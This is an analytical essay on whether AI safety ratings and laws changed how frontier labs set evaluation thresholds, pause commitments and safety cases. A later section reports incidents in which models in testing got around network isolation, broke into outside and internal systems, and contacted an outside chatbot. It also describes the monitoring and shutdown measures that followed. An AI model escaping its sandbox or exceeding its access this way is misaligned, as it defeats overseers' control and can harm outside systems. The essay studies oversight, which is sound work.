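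Max Tegmark, the institute's president, sees this as evidence of influence. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now took part, after little or no interest at first. He did not name a decision that had changed, and he runs the organisation that produces the Index, though he may well have heard about the impact from people inside the companies. Participation also stopped growing after the winter, going from five of eight companies (63%) to five of nine (56%).

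Companies have another reason to answer the survey, because a response counts towards their Information Sharing grade. With equal weights, it would be worth up to 0.07 points of the overall score. That is an easy gain, since answering takes staff time but doesn't require a company to test its models differently. Little of the survey is about thresholds. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing, while nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams combined.

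Some companies have disputed their grades. Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that the raters had not taken all of its safety work into account. Mistral, which came last in Summer 2026, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify a model. Publishing the weights lets Mistral's customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build in, and lets outsiders examine it.

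This objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as those on safeguards that a company can apply only to a model on its own servers, but it doesn't excuse the lack of published tests for dangerous abilities. Customers who can add safety controls can also remove them, and Mistral cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A criterion for ruling out dangerous abilities therefore matters more for Mistral than for a company that can block users.

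Anthropic read the AI Lab Watch scorecard closely enough to correct it in 2024. The corrections changed Anthropic's score, but they are not evidence that the scorecard changed Anthropic's tests.

### Thresholds in OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's biology tests are a more promising case, because the criticism was specific and reached the people responsible. In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman criticised this in June. In October Reed and colleagues gave the report a zero for the same omission, after sending OpenAI's safety team a summary of its grades. In 2026 OpenAI published numerical thresholds for three biology tests of GPT-5.5, the kind of number the critics had found missing.

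STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, and OpenAI published thresholds for biology but not for AI research. This is also what one would expect if OpenAI had STREAM in mind. If it had decided to be more open about thresholds in general, it would probably have published them for the other tests too.

However, if the STREAM grades influenced OpenAI, they did not have the same influence on the other two companies that Reed and colleagues criticised. Google DeepMind still keeps its alert thresholds private. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests in its report on Claude Opus 4, but the institute's staff recorded none for any biology test of Claude Opus 4.7.

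OpenAI also had other reasons to publish. It was already using indicative thresholds internally before the STREAM comparison, so it may have just decided to share them. California's law, which requires developers to summarise their test results, also took effect in the meantime. OpenAI answered only part of the criticism. It gave a threshold for each of three tests, but still did not say which combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion, as the graders had asked it to. Some influence from STREAM and Stein-Perlman seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one company and one subject.

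### Weaker promises to pause

The test should apply equally to changes for the worse. The largest of these was version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic had also committed to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

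Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its preset capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report according to which the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

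In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

None of these reasons involves a rating. No rater had asked for the change, and the Index's reviewers criticised it. The ratings therefore probably did not cause the retreat, but they did little to discourage it. Anthropic's overall score in the Index was 2.67 before version 3.0 and 2.66 after it, and its safety framework grade rose.

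The argument about competition may justify refusing to promise a pause while rivals continue, but a company can publish the score that would show danger without promising to stop when a model reaches it. Only the argument about ambiguity applies to thresholds. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic still says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

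Anthropic defines one threshold partly in numbers, for AI that automates research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic compares that speed with both the speed it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

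In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, which requires an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough.

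Anthropic's promise to delay still depends on this threshold. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses it, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

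The Summer 2026 Index describes similar retreats elsewhere. Its reviewers said that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also weakened its own. SaferAI had given Meta 90% in 2025 for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, but the high mark evidently did not stop Meta from weakening that policy.

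OpenAI made its change long before the criticism. Its April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI said it would make any such change cautiously and publicly. One Index reviewer objected that under such conditions, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and the institute warned of a race to the bottom. The objection is fair, but by then the clause had remained in place through two editions of the Index.

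The same companies have become more willing to discuss a joint pause. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. Their support depends on several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals also lack a threshold, because the companies have not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

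### What the laws require

The evidence that laws changed what companies publish is stronger than the evidence that ratings did, because some companies say they were responding to laws. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework also acknowledges emerging standards for managing AI risk, such as ISO 42001. Anthropic addresses legal requirements, including the definitions in California's law, in a separate compliance framework. The institute also linked the fuller frameworks that five companies had published by mid-2026 to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe.

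This meets the condition that most of the supposed effects of ratings fail, since OpenAI names the laws as its reason for publishing. It doesn't follow that the laws have produced measurable thresholds, because they ask for different things:

| Law or commitment | What it asks for on thresholds |
|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards; voluntary |
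| EU code of practice | "Clear and measurable thresholds" |
| California's SB 53 | A description of the thresholds the developer uses |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Safety frameworks on California's model |

The European code goes furthest by calling for measurable thresholds, but a measurable threshold need not be a number, as Amazon's undefined "material uplift" shows. A year after the code appeared, the Index still found that thresholds in the companies' frameworks were "rarely quantitative".

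California leaves more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. In applying the law, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. A strict requirement could do more to get companies to set thresholds than another round of grades would, because companies are legally bound to follow it.

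New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither can have compelled the changes of 2025 and 2026, though companies may have been preparing for the laws. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Depending on what they are allowed to examine, the auditors could check whether a company chose its threshold before it saw the result, which none of the raters can do.

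The laws can explain why companies wrote longer frameworks, but they explain the thresholds in OpenAI's biology tests less well, because the institute's legal extracts contain no requirement for rule-out criteria.

Companies also influence governments. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform early AI laws, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. It had hoped for this "race to the top" when it wrote the policy. If Anthropic is right, companies were copying one another before most of the ratings existed, and some later improvements may also have come from copying.

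### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI changed its practices more in the five months after July 2026 than after any edition of the Index. That July, during a test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that this incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks had underlined the growing risks.

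OpenAI had by then paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not just as a reaction to the breach; neither explanation involves a rating.

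One later change matches a recommendation in the Index. In July the institute reported that outside testing of OpenAI's model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and it recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use began. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. A model must now pass a safety review before each move to a new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the document. Before staff can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily the company can monitor it.

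The July breach explains OpenAI's change better than the institute's recommendation does. According to the article, OpenAI tightened its requirements because of the breach. Models escaped isolation in it, which is also an obvious reason to check them before giving them access to the company's source code and internal messages, as OpenAI does at the second stage. The institute's criticism was specific, and the change came four months later and addressed much of it. The recommendation may have helped somebody at OpenAI argue for the change, but the institute's finding was about outside testers, and OpenAI runs its new checks before internal use itself.

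OpenAI now gives precise figures for how fast it can stop a model. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

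These figures are useful for assessing OpenAI's safeguards, but they measure only how quickly the company notices a problem, investigates it and stops the model. They don't show what a model would have to do, or score, for somebody to order a stop. In September most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, and a threshold agreed in advance might have shortened it. By pausing, OpenAI did what the raters wanted companies to promise, but it did so after an incident, not because of a test score.

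OpenAI is moving towards using safety cases for decisions about training. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, and companies in aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. Earlier that month, it had judged Astra against a capability threshold described in words.

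A safety case could be better than a single threshold because it can combine evidence on abilities, safeguards and monitoring. But it also needs a standard, because without one nobody can tell when the case has failed.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If decisions relied on such cases, he argues, they would depend on unprincipled judgments made under great pressure to continue, and companies could keep taking risks with official approval. He also thinks the arguments are so complex that it would be hard to write an industry standard for them.

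His objection also applies to Anthropic, which now asks for a strong argument where it once relied on fixed levels. It is less convincing as a reason to give up on criteria altogether. Even a developer that doesn't know what would prove a model safe can often say what would defeat its own argument, such as outside testers getting past the safeguards within a certain number of hours. STREAM's sample answer lists five such conditions, and a developer could write similar ones into a safety case before testing begins.
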